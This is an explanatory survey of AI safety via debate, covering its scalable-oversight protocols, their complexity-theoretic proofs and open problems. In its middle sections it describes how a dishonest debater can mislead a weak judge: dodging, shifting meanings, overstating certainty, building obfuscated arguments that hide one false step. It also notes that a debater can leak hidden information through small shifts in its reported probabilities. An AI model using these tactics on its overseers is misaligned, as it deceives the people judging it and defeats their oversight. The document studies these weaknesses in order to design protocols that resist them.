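# Open theoretical problems and research agendas in AI safety via debate

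## What debate is and what its proofs assume

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems to give true answers to questions that people cannot settle unaided. Two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a weaker judge, usually a person, and training rewards the one the judge picks as the winner. The hope is that under well-chosen rules the best way to win is to be right. Researchers have proved versions of this for several sets of rules, within mathematical models that idealize the debaters, their arguments, the judge and the training. How well the proofs apply to real systems depends on those idealizations, and theorists have spent much of the time since 2018 trying to relax them.

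### Rewarding work that people cannot check

Developers train AI systems partly by reward. A person, or a model that imitates people's ratings, scores what the system produces, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. This works as long as the rater can tell good work from bad. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) compares training when the rater can't to hiring a physicist and paying them by how good their answers look to a layperson, which encourages lazy and incorrect answers. It also cites an agent in a three-dimensional simulator that learned the wrong behaviour because it looked right in the flat video clip the rater watched.

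Human feedback can also be too expensive to collect. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024; first released in 2023) gives the example of a language model that drafts contracts. Misplaced commas in legal texts have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so every passage matters, but paying an expert to read a whole contract for a single training label is far too expensive. This is an instance of what researchers call scalable oversight, the general problem of how to give a system accurate feedback when the people giving it have less skill or time than the work demands.

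### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) begins by sorting tasks by what a person can contribute. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image, but can only recognize when others are done well, such as a robot's backflip. For harder tasks, one could train a second system to point out flaws in the first one's work. But an alleged flaw may be too subtle for a person to judge, or may itself be mistaken, so the criticism needs its own critic. Following this chain of criticism to its end produces a debate.

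A debate protocol is the set of rules for a debate. In the basic protocol, two AI systems see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making brief statements, up to a limit, and a person then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. The debaters can be two copies of one model that trains by playing against itself, as Go programs do. After training, a developer can use the model's answer without running the debate. Most later theory gives the debaters unequal roles, with Alice defending an answer and Bob attacking or assessing it.

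The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical matter for each setting. One of their examples, a debate about how many primes lie below some bound, shows why it might be true. Suppose Alice says there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She must split the range in half and give a count for each part. She says four for 0 to 7, which is true, and three for 8 to 15, which is false. Her two counts have to add up to seven, so at least one had to be false. Bob picks the upper half, and Alice splits it again, saying one prime for 8 to 11 and two for 12 to 15. Bob picks 12 to 15, and she says one for 12 and 13 and one for 14 and 15. Bob picks the last pair, so Alice has to name a prime in it, and she says 15. The judge divides 15 by three and sees that it is not prime, so Bob wins.

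The judge has checked four sums and tested one number. The same debate about the primes below 2^1000 takes a thousand splits, even though that range contains too many numbers to list.

Debates in ordinary language can narrow in the same way. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) describes a debate about a large change to a computer program. Bob claims that one function returns a wrong value on a certain input. Alice defends the function by tracing it step by step. Bob picks out a step that calls a software library, Alice cites the library's documentation, and Bob replies that the version running in production differs from the documented one. The judge looks up the version number without having to understand the rest of the code.

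Both debates follow a single line through a vast tree of possible arguments and counterarguments. Irving and colleagues argue that when strong opponents choose the line, its outcome is evidence about the whole tree, much as an amateur can guess which of two professional Go players is better by watching one game. The drawback is that a debater loses by switching lines or by having a single point refuted, however good the other points were.

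Irving and colleagues supported the intuition with a theorem. Suppose the judge is an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the length of the question. Alone, the judge can settle questions in the class P. Shown one supporting statement, it can settle those in NP, whose answers are easy to check once found. With more turns, the answer is yes if Alice can make a statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she can make another, and so on, until the judge accepts. With polynomially many turns and perfect play, debate can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and any amount of time. Irving and colleagues call the result only an analogy, since the theorem concerns debaters with unlimited computing power.

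In their one machine experiment, which was small, the judge was an image classifier that had to recognize handwritten digits from six visible pixels. With random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest player each committed to a digit and took turns revealing pixels, accuracy rose to 88.9%. The players were search programs with full access to the judge, so the experiment is evidence about the game but hardly any evidence about whether debaters would learn to play it.

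### Claims, trees and the human oracle

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes arguments more explicitly than earlier work. In its example, an AI system has written a social science paper and claims that one of the paper's statistical assumptions is justified. There are, say, 99 published papers on the subject, and everyone agrees beforehand to accept the claim if a majority of them are correct and support it. The claim then breaks into 99 subclaims, one for each published paper. The aggregator is the rule that turns the subclaims' truth values into a verdict, here a majority vote. A stricter aggregator would require all the subclaims to be true.

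Each subclaim can break into further subclaims, about a paper's data or its methods, until the pieces are simple enough for a person to judge directly. The result is a decomposition tree. The parties fix the aggregator in advance, while Alice usually produces the tree during the debate. If every claim splits into q subclaims and the tree is d levels deep, it has q^d leaves. With 99 subclaims per claim and three levels, a human judge would have to answer 970,299 questions to check every leaf. A debate follows a single path down the tree, so the judge answers only one of them.

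The human oracle, at the leaves of the debate, is the theorists' model of human judgment. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) models it as a function from questions to probability distributions over answers, because people do not always answer the same question in the same way. One can query the oracle but cannot look inside it. In the doubly-efficient debate paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that, in practice, the debaters' access to the oracle means they can predict what people would say, with no guarantee that they report it truthfully, while the judge's access means asking actual people.

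The closed box also explains why there are two debaters. Results in complexity theory show that a single powerful prover can convince a weak verifier, but they no longer hold when the computation includes calls to a box whose workings nobody can inspect. Competition between provers recovers much of the lost power.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau et al., 2025) uses M for the computation of expanding the entire tree, with every argument and counterargument, and asking a person at every leaf. M is too large to run, and debate is a shortcut to its result. The case for debate therefore requires both that the debate gives the same answer as M and that M's answer is true. The theorems address the first claim, while the second is an assumption about people and about the kinds of truth that step-by-step argument can reach.

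### Completeness, soundness and equilibrium

Completeness guarantees that an honest debater defending a correct answer can win. In the prime debate, an Alice who says "six" and gives true counts throughout wins whichever halves Bob picks. Soundness guarantees that a debater defending a wrong answer can be beaten. When Alice says "seven", Bob always has a false count to choose. When chance affects the outcome, the definitions use thresholds. Under the strongest rules, an honest Alice with a correct answer wins with probability at least c, and a wrong answer wins against an honest Bob with probability at most s, where c is above one half and s is below it. A protocol needs both guarantees, because it could be sound by rejecting every answer, which would make it useless, or complete by accepting every answer, which would make it dangerous.

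Neither guarantee covers what debaters will do when each is trying to win. The theory models this behavior as an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only its own. If Alice says "seven" against a competent Bob, their strategies are not in equilibrium, because she would do better by switching to "six". Brown-Cohen and colleagues count a protocol as successful if Alice answers almost all questions correctly in every equilibrium.

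Debate proofs establish equilibria of different strengths. Li and colleagues prove that in their protocol honesty is a dominant strategy, the best choice whatever the opponent does. The 2025 protocol has a weaker guarantee. For each dishonest strategy Alice might use, Bob has a strategy that beats it on average, but which one works depends on how she plays. This corresponds to a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy first and the other responds.

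The main protocols so far are these.

| Protocol | First released | Introduced by |
|---|---|---|
| Original debate | May 2018 | Irving and colleagues |
| Debate with cross-examination | 2020, from work in 2019 | Barnes and colleagues |
| Doubly-efficient debate | November 2023 | Brown-Cohen and colleagues |
| Prover-estimator debate | June 2025 | Brown-Cohen and colleagues |
| Fractional block sensitivity debate | October 2026 | Li and colleagues |

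### From a theorem to a system people can trust

Six conditions must hold for a proof of this kind to justify believing a trained system's answers. Some are hypotheses of the theorems, and others are so basic to the formal model that they are easy to overlook.

The debaters must be able to find the moves that the proof relies on. Bob must know which half of the range Alice has miscounted. This is easy below 16, but below 2^1000 the best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would need on the order of 2^500 steps. If Bob cannot find the flaw, a false argument survives, and if Alice cannot find it either, the argument is called obfuscated. The debaters must also be about equally able, because a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob cannot refute. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) doubt that real debates will pair equally able models, one of them truthful,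 and they design proofs for a single model instead.

The argument must also tolerate small errors, a property called stability. If 66 of the 99 papers support the claim, 17 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, but if only 50 do, one error is enough. Without stability, a single unnoticed mistake can decide the verdict, or, if the protocol rejects fragile arguments, a correct answer goes unproved.

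Having many pieces of evidence helps only when they are independent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that enough independent evidence can make a fragile argument stable, but their protocol does not check for independence. If all 66 papers reused one faulty dataset, their shared error would look like broad agreement.

Claims in a debate need definite meanings, because if a word changes meaning from one subclaim to the next, every leaf can be true as the judge reads it while the conclusion is false. Barnes and colleagues ran debates between people on physics puzzles and found that the dishonest side, when pressed, would claim to have meant whatever was convenient. They introduced cross-examination to address this.

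The human answers have to be good enough. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that formal analyses of debate treat human judgments as correct by definition, whereas a real person may carry out a check wrongly. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out over training but worry about systematic errors, which recur in the same direction. Where those occur, a debate can faithfully reproduce the resource-intensive computation, including its mistakes.

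Finally, training has to reach the equilibrium, or the proof does not apply to the trained debaters. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that a winning strategy can exist that no learner can find, and that earlier theory largely left learning out. In their model, a few misjudged debates can cause many more wrong answers, so this condition depends on the one about human judgment.

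Even when all six conditions hold, the guarantee covers little beyond the verdict. A debater usually has many honest ways to win and can choose among them for reasons other than winning. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) analyze this problem in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, using a version of doubly-efficient debate in which Alice reports probabilities. She can shift her reports slightly without reducing her chance of winning, and over many rounds these shifts can convey substantial information about something the judge never asked about.

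## When neither debater can find the flaw

The 2018 theorem of Irving and colleagues assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find a false subclaim to attack when Alice lies. In practice, Bob has roughly the same limited computing power as Alice. She can lie with little computation by writing down subclaims that add up to her answer, while he may have to search an enormous number of possibilities to find the false one. The theorem does not cover debates under these limits, which are the kind that training would set up.

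In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe how they had hoped to get around this. A model might understand a subject through compact concepts that would take an astronomical number of steps to spell out for a layperson, but in a debate it would only have to spell out the part under attack. Debates between people convinced them that this hope was too optimistic.

### The physics debates

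The work began at OpenAI in the second half of 2019, with people playing the AI systems. The debaters knew more physics than the judges, who were laypeople. In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes said the judges came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems. In one, a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts, and the reader has to decide whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises. One debater defended the right answer honestly and the other defended a wrong one. Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

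The early free-text debates did not work reliably, even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Other judges paid too little attention, so the researchers introduced a screening test. Judges had to get all five critical-reasoning questions right. They also had to get at least one easy physics question wrong, which ensured that the debated problems were still hard for them.

The dishonest debaters found a series of exploits, and Barnes and Christiano list the rule changes that answered them. The main ones were these.

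| What the dishonest debater did | Change to the rules |
|---|---|
| Dodged questions and steered away from weak points | Both sides list claims and objections, and the next round is about one disputed claim |
| Made true claims that together gave a false impression | Each round includes a question about which answer its claims support |
| Changed the meaning of an ambiguous statement | Cross-examination of a copy of the debater that has not seen the later rounds |
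| Kept returning to the same question so that the debate never ended | A debater pays part of its score to choose where the debate goes next |
| Overstated its certainty | Scores reward accurate probabilities instead of wins |

The last change shows how easily a reasonable rule can reward dishonesty. Suppose the honest debater gives the correct probability for a claim, 98%, and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the judge picks whoever was closer to the outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time.

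None of these changes stopped the obfuscated argument, in which the dishonest debater presents a large argument that fails if any step is wrong, and a few steps are wrong. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows where the errors are. The new rules let the honest debater steer the debate to a weak point, but only if they know where one is. Cross-examination doesn't help because the dishonest debater can answer every question consistently.

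Barnes and Christiano give a recipe for such arguments that is easiest to follow in formal logic. Suppose Alice has to defend a false claim, F. She picks a statement X that, as far as either debater can tell, is as likely to be true as false. She then claims that X is true and that X implies F. Exactly one of these claims is false. It is the first if X is false and the second if X is true, because a true statement cannot imply a false one. She defends each claim with two more, using a new statement that seems equally likely to be true or false. She constructs them so that a true claim rests on two true ones and a false claim rests on one true and one false. At the tenth level, only one of the 1,024 claims is false, and a debate that picked its path at random would reach it about once in a thousand tries.

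A dishonest debater looks for a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right, has about even odds if the answer is wrong, and sounds like something an honest debater would say. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could build a convincing obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying. This evidence is limited because they built the arguments themselves and had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

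Rejecting every large argument in which Bob suspects a hidden error would not solve the problem, because a dishonest Bob can claim to suspect one in a sound argument. The honest arguments in these debates were also large, some with about 30 claims when less than half of the tree was written out. A judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim at the bottom to side with the honest debater on it. An expert who has solved many similar problems may sense which argument is suspect, but cannot easily justify that feeling to a layperson.

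### Primality and factoring

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. Fast tests can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. Finding the factors is much harder, and RSA encryption depends on that difficulty.

Suppose Alice falsely says that RSA-2048 is prime. She picks a dividing point and claims that there is no prime factor below it and none above it. Bob runs a primality test and knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he does not know which. If he could reliably tell, he could factor the number by repeating the process on smaller and smaller ranges. So he can only guess, and Alice then divides whichever range he picks again.

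Now suppose Alice honestly says that the number is not prime. She cites the result of a primality test and proves the test is reliable by arguing that a certain lemma is true and that it implies the test never calls a prime number composite. A dishonest Bob replies that one of these steps is wrong, though he cannot say which. The honest Bob said the same thing about the factoring argument.

If the judge checks a few steps of each argument, every step from the primality argument will be correct, and so will almost every step from the factoring argument. To tell the two apart this way, the judge has to check so many steps that the debate saves no work. The debaters might as well write out their proofs in full and let a model trained to imitate humans check every line.

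A capable mathematician can quickly tell whether a proposed lemma is true, and so would know where to look if the primality proof contained an error. Nobody has a comparable skill for the ranges in the factoring argument. Barnes and Christiano expect that an honest debater could explain this difference to the judge, so they do not think the factoring argument itself would defeat debate. They worry about the physics arguments, where they could find no such difference.

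They conclude that debate can establish only what debaters with limited computation could have verified. In complexity terms, debate between polynomial-time debaters can solve only problems in MA, the class of problems whose answers have a short proof that a fast, randomized judge can check. The theorem for debaters with unlimited computation covered PSPACE, which researchers believe is far larger.

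### Writing out the whole argument

Alice cannot hide a flaw from Bob if she has to write down every step in a form that he can check. Doubly-efficient debate, described in a 2024 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, takes this approach. Alice carries out the task in steps that a person could assess. She records each step and predicts any human judgment it depends on. Bob reads the record and names a step that he says is wrong. The judge checks only that step, and the result decides the debate.

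An honest Bob can find any error by going through the record himself. If the task takes T steps, the honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps to do it and win the debate, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments does not grow with the length of the task.

A more elaborate version allows for disagreement among people. Suppose the task is to review research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and Alice leaves out a study because of a flaw in its methods. She predicts that three quarters of people would see the flaw. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks human raters, and Alice wins if the share who agree with her is close enough to three quarters.

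The proof for this version requires that small errors in the predictions have only a limited effect on the final result. The number of human answers needed grows with the square of K, which measures this effect. That number stays constant as tasks get longer, but with K equal to one and the constants in the published protocol, the judge must collect about 20 million answers to settle the disputed step. The theorem therefore describes how the amount of human oversight grows but can't be used to estimate how much would be needed in practice.

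Doubly-efficient debate also covers fewer problems than the 2018 theorem, because Alice must be able to produce the complete record. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), a follow-up post from the same research team, considers a model that has learned an efficient shortcut from its training data. A human-checkable version of its reasoning might be as long as the training data. Barnes described a similar case to Filan, in which a model's argument relies on a rule of thumb having worked on every example it was given. The judge cannot confirm this without going through the examples.

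To save work, Alice could write a short record in steps that only an AI system can assess, and expand only the step Bob disputes. But she could then choose steps that neither of them can assess, such as the ranges in the factoring argument, which would bring back the original problem.

The post explores a way for Bob to expose Alice. He multiplies two primes he has chosen and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a certain range. He knows the answer, and if she does not, he has evidence that she could not have known it for the original number. This works in general only if Bob can make up problems that look just like Alice's and whose answers he knows. The post gives a counterexample based on a cryptographic hash function, a scrambling procedure that is easy to run and very hard to reverse. In that case, Bob cannot feasibly produce even one suitable problem together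 with its solution.

### Putting probabilities on the subclaims

In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, Bob only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true. He no longer has to find the flaw.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob assigns a probability to each subclaim. These can depend on the answers to earlier subclaims, so he can express the belief that exactly one is false without saying which.
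4. Alice picks a subclaim to pursue and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. That subclaim becomes the new claim, and the debate returns to step 2. In the last round, a person judges the claim directly.

Alice earns rewards by predicting Bob's errors. After each split, her reward depends on the difference between the probability Bob gave the claim earlier and the one implied by his new probabilities for its subclaims. If the two differ in the direction Alice predicted, she gains and Bob loses the same amount. If they differ in the other direction, she loses. If she said his probability was about right, neither gains anything. She also receives a small starting reward, which increases with the probability Bob gives her answer.

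The stakes grow by a ratio r each round. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) explains that r must be at least 1/ε, where ε is the size of the errors in Bob's probabilities that the argument can tolerate. If ε is 0.01, the stakes in each round are at least 100 times those in the round before.

The growing stakes protect an honest Alice. Suppose her claim is true and Bob gives it a probability of 10%. She says this is too low and offers true subclaims to support it. If Bob gives them high probabilities, he contradicts his 10% and she wins the bet. If he gives them low probabilities, she pursues the one he rated lowest, for higher stakes. He can keep doing this only until the last round, when a person judges the claim and Alice wins more than she lost in the earlier rounds.

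Suppose that Alice is lying. She offers 100 subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each subclaim a 1% chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is almost certainly true, so his estimate is off by one percentage point. If she hides the flaw in the same way in the next round, his error falls to at most a hundredth of a point. Alice earns money only from errors she can predict, and there are hardly any. Her starting reward is also close to zero, because Bob knew from the beginning that her answer was wrong.

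Alice will generally know something about where the flaw is, and Bob needs probabilities that she cannot distinguish from the truth even with that knowledge. The proof has to show that he can find them with a reasonable amount of computation. It starts with Bob treating every combination of answers as equally likely. If a test based on Alice's abilities reveals a pattern in his errors, the proof adjusts his probabilities slightly to reduce that pattern, then repeats the process.

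This procedure is online gradient descent, a standard method for improving a guess in small steps, even when an adversary chooses the objections. A known theorem limits how much worse the guesses can do, on average, than any fixed alternative. One such alternative is the truth, which is open to no objection. So Alice must run out of objections after a limited number of corrections, and Bob's final strategy applies those corrections in order. The number of corrections depends on the number of subclaims in each round and how precise Bob has to be, but not on how hard the flaw is to find, which is why the proof works for obfuscated arguments.

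With these probabilities, Bob can keep Alice's expected reward close to zero if she lies, but she can secure a small positive expected reward if she is honest and has a suitable argument. Under the theorem's assumptions, Alice answers correctly with probability greater than 1 − 4ε in every approximate equilibrium in which she commits to her strategy first. If ε is 0.01, that probability is more than 96%.

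### Barnes's objection

Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes praised the formal work but said it should not substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break claims into parts. She also found the paper's title, which includes the phrase "avoiding obfuscation", a bit misleading. Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues, asked her why, suggesting that she might already have known that obfuscated arguments should threaten only completeness. He said he would expect the new result to significantly change the views of most people familiar with the problem. He also wondered whether she thought Bob's strategy was too inefficient to matter in practice.

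Barnes replied that she had always seen the problem as one of completeness. A protocol can be sound by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. The original post posed the problem of distinguishing obfuscated arguments from honest ones, and she did not think the new protocol solved the examples given there.

An honest Alice may make an argument with 100 steps, all of them true and all of them necessary, as in a proof that a number is prime. A dishonest Bob can give each step a 1% chance of being false and treat the steps as independent, which makes the conclusion only 37% likely. None of his probabilities is off by more than one percentage point, so Alice has no large error to expose. Even if she knows for certain that every step is true, the protocol gives her no good way to show it. The completeness theorem excludes such cases by requiring stability, the subject of the next section.

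Irving agreed with Barnes's assessment. He wrote that to win, an honest Alice needs a stable, compact argument and must know the right answer to each of its subclaims. The post explicitly leaves open whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. Pfau agreed that this was a priority and suggested a way to measure it. Debaters who can see a textbook proof would argue about whether it uses a particular theorem, in front of a judge who cannot see the proof. They would have to appeal to what makes a proof natural or clear, and Pfau was not sure what independent evidence would look like in that setting.

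Barnes is right about the problem as Barnes and Christiano stated it in 2020. Prover-estimator debate rejects both obfuscated arguments and sound ones that are large and fragile. It adds a proof, which earlier recursive protocols lacked, that a Bob with bounded resources can resist the false arguments. It also adds a precise condition under which true arguments succeed.

Barnes sees two kinds of hope for the rest. Obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct for arbitrary claims or because honest debaters can usually find a compact and stable argument instead. She thinks it plausible that the honest side in her experiments used poor tactics and could have relied more on separate lines of evidence. Alternatively, someone may design a protocol that detects whether the debaters would know where to look if there were a flaw. Nobody had found such a protocol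 when she wrote, but it would accept the primality proof and reject the factoring argument.

### What the proof leaves open

Bob needs more computing power than Alice. The difference does not grow quickly with the size of the problem, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe it as small. But the bound on Bob's work contains a factor of 2^(2q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round, and q must be large when ε is small. For an ε of 0.1, the theorem's formula gives a minimum of about 80 subclaims, ignoring its unspecified constants. The factor is then 2^160, which is more work than any computer could do. This is an upper limit, and a cleverer Bob might need much less. The paper leaves open whether he must do a large amount of extra work.

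The proof also shows only that Bob's strategy exists. Each correction in the gradient descent compares his probabilities with the true answers, which take exponential time to compute. The paper states that nobody can run the algorithm. In practice, ordinary training would have to find a good strategy for Bob using the rewards from actual debates, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

Alice has to be extremely accurate. The completeness proof assumes that a single strategy lets her answer every question in the decomposition correctly, including those the debate never reaches. For the equilibrium result, she may fall short of this on at most a fraction ε/4n of inputs, where n is the input length in bits. With ε at 0.1 and an input of 1,000 bits, that is one input in 40,000. Irving explained that the theory cannot simply drop this requirement, because known algebraic techniques can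 rewrite a problem so that every answer has plenty of independent support, but Alice may have no means of answering the rewritten subclaims.

Finally, Bob must know what Alice knows. His strategy in the proof uses her abilities, so she has no private knowledge to use against him. A commenter on the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob does not. Irving answered that the theory assumes the two are the same model or similar ones. He did not think Alice should be able to hide things from Bob if Bob can also see her reasoning or the context she works from, but he said that this breaks down if Alice is a stronger or very different model.

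### How few judgments a debate needs

Even with ideal debaters, debate would be of little use if people had to read most of what the debaters wrote. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) measure this burden by debate query complexity, the smallest number of bits that a judge must read from the question and the transcript to reach the right verdict. They prove that if a debate can settle a problem efficiently, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length, which is around 20 for a question of a million bits.

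In the proof, after an ordinary debate, Alice writes out the full calculation that a judge who had read everything would use to reach a verdict, broken into elementary logical operations. Bob then names one operation that he says is wrong. The judge reads its location and Alice's values for its output and two inputs. If the calculation has m operations, the location takes about log₂ m bits and the values take three more, so doubling the length of the calculation adds one bit to what the judge reads.

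The judge cannot do much better. Each bit has two possible values, so a judge who reads k bits can reach at most 2^k different places. If the answer depends on every bit of an n-bit question, the judge must be able to reach all n bits, which takes at least log₂ n reads. Letting the judge choose places at random saves at most about three reads.

Most of the 20 bits only tell the judge which operation Bob is disputing, so they are not equivalent to 20 human judgments on a difficult question. The judge in this model also follows a fixed calculation, whereas the judge in doubly-efficient debate consults people about matters of opinion. Both debaters again have unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which operation to name. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the number of queries stays logarithmic when the debaters have limited computing power, and how many more queries a judge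 would need if the verdict also depended on human values.

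## When one wrong step overturns the conclusion

Prover-estimator debate accepts only stable arguments. A long chain in which every step must hold is not stable, because one error breaks it, but an argument that rests on many separate pieces of evidence can survive several errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the difference with code review. Reviewers find it hard to spot a bug by reading, but they can often guess where bugs are likely and ask for tests there. The prover should then supply enough tests to show that the code probably works even if the estimator doubts any one of them.

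Stability proved difficult to define precisely. The June 2025 version of the prover-estimator theorem contained an error that came from its definition, which limited errors in conditional probabilities, the chance that a subclaim is false given the answers to the earlier ones. A July 2026 revision limits the overall chance that each subclaim is false. These two chances can differ greatly. If exactly one of 100 subclaims is false and nobody knows which, each has an overall chance of 1%, but once the first 99 turn out to be true, the last is certain to be false.

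Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error, repaired it and joined the paper as authors. Under the new definition, an argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the verdict is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε. If ρ is 4, a 1% chance of error in each subclaim can cause at most a 4% chance of error in the verdict. After the repair, the theorem also has different figures. Alice now answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε, and the bound on Bob's work, which grows as ε shrinks, contains 2^(3q) instead of 2^(2q).

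### Measuring fragility

The number ρ comes from query complexity, the study of how many entries of a list an algorithm must read to learn some fact about the whole list. It is called fractional block sensitivity there. *Rational degree is polynomially related to degree* (2026) traces the notion to Tal (2013) and Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan (2016).

The definition starts from Alice's list of answers to the subclaims. A sensitive block is a set of subclaims such that the verdict changes if Alice is wrong about exactly those. When 66 of 99 papers support a claim and the aggregator is a majority vote, any 17 of the supporting papers form a sensitive block. Give each sensitive block B a weight w(B). Then ρ is the answer to this problem:

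Maximize Σ w(B) over all sensitive blocks, subject to w(B) ≥ 0 and, for every subclaim i, Σ w(B) ≤ 1 over the blocks that contain i.

This is a linear program, a problem of maximizing or minimizing a sum under constraints that are also sums. Every linear program has a partner, called its dual, with the same optimal value. Here the dual puts weights t(i) on the subclaims instead of the blocks:

Minimize Σ t(i) over all subclaims, subject to t(i) ≥ 0 and, for every sensitive block B, Σ t(i) ≥ 1 over the subclaims in B.

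*Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes the first problem as packing blocks without overloading any entry, and the second as spreading weight over the entries to hit every block.

The two problems describe a game of hide-and-seek. Alice chooses block B to falsify with probability w(B)/ρ. She overturns the verdict every time, although each subclaim is false at most 1/ρ of the time. Bob chooses subclaim i to inspect with probability t(i)/ρ. Whichever block Alice falsifies, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of inspecting one of its subclaims. Neither can do better against an opponent who plays this way.

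A majority vote treats all supporting papers alike, so with 66 in support, Bob puts a weight of 1/17 on each of them and none on the others. Any sensitive block contains at least 17 supporting papers, so its weight is at least 1. The total weight is 66/17, or about 3.9, which Li and colleagues round to a ρ of 4. The same calculation gives the following values for other margins.

| Alice's claim about 99 subclaims | Errors needed to overturn the verdict | ρ | Bob's chance of picking a false subclaim |
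|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule, all 99 true | 50 | 2.0 | 51% |
| Majority rule, 80 true | 31 | 2.6 | 39% |
| Majority rule, 66 true | 17 | 3.9 | 26% |
| Majority rule, 55 true | 6 | 9.2 | 11% |
| Majority rule, 50 true | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| "All must hold" rule, all 99 true | 1 | 99 | 1% |

ρ depends on Alice's answers as well as on the rule. Suppose the rule is that all 99 subclaims must hold, and Alice claims that the conclusion is false because the 40th fails. If she is lying about the conclusion, the 40th subclaim must be true, so Bob knows to check that one and ρ is 1. Under this rule, it is much easier to establish that one subclaim fails than that all 99 hold.

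### The 2026 protocol

In 2026 Li and colleagues, including the three researchers who repaired the earlier theorem, published a protocol based directly on this measure. The parties agree beforehand on an aggregator, a depth d and a limit for ρ. The debate then runs as follows.

1. Alice answers the question.
2. She splits the claim into q subclaims and states whether each is true. If the aggregator, applied to these answers, does not give her original answer, she loses.
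3. Bob computes the fractional block sensitivity at her answers. If it exceeds the limit, she loses.
4. Otherwise, Bob picks one subclaim at random, using the probabilities from the dual program.
5. That subclaim becomes the new claim, and the debate returns to step 2. After d rounds, a person judges the last claim directly. Alice wins if the person agrees with her.

To see why this catches lies, suppose that Alice's answer to the current claim is wrong and that she has passed both checks. Correcting every subclaim she is wrong about would give the true list and change the verdict, so those subclaims form a sensitive block. The dual weights on any sensitive block add up to at least 1, and all the weights add up to at most ρ. Bob therefore picks one of her false answers with probability at least 1/ρ.

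If he does, Alice enters the next round defending another wrong answer, and the same reasoning applies. The chance that she is still defending a wrong answer after d rounds, or has already lost, is at least (1/ρ)^d. If she is still defending one then, the person contradicts her.

With a ρ of 4 and three levels, one run has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie. If the judge repeats the debate and rejects Alice's answer after a single loss, 191 runs are enough to catch a lie at least 95% of the time. Each run takes one human judgment, while an exhaustive search of a tree with 99 subclaims per claim takes 970,299 judgments. This advantage shrinks and then disappears as arguments become more fragile. Reaching the same 95% detection rate takes about 374,000 runs with a ρ of 50. With a ρ of 99 it takes about 2.9 million, so checking every leaf once would take fewer judgments.

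The number of runs still grows exponentially with depth. At ten levels, a ρ of 4 requires about 3.1 million runs. Li and colleagues assume depth grows only logarithmically with the question's length, which keeps the number of runs polynomial.

Repetition doesn't hurt an honest Alice in the model, because she wins every run, but this assumes that the human oracle never errs. If people wrongly rejected one true leaf in a hundred, she would lose at least one of 191 runs about 85% of the time, so a real judge would need a rule that allows some losses instead of rejecting after one.

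### What improved and what did not

The new guarantee is worst-case and covers every false answer separately, whereas prover-estimator debate guarantees only that Bob can beat lies on average over a distribution of questions.

Bob's task is also simpler. The bound on his work in prover-estimator debate includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is about 10^89 for 99 subclaims. In the new protocol, he follows the same instructions against every opponent, and he only has to understand how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, not whether any of them is true. This is why honesty can be a dominant strategy and why an ordinary program could play Bob's part.

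The protocol's response to an obfuscated argument depends on whether a single error could overturn the conclusion. If the conclusion would survive a few errors, it can be false only if many subclaims are false, so random sampling finds one. If a single hidden error could be decisive, Bob rejects the argument without looking for the error.

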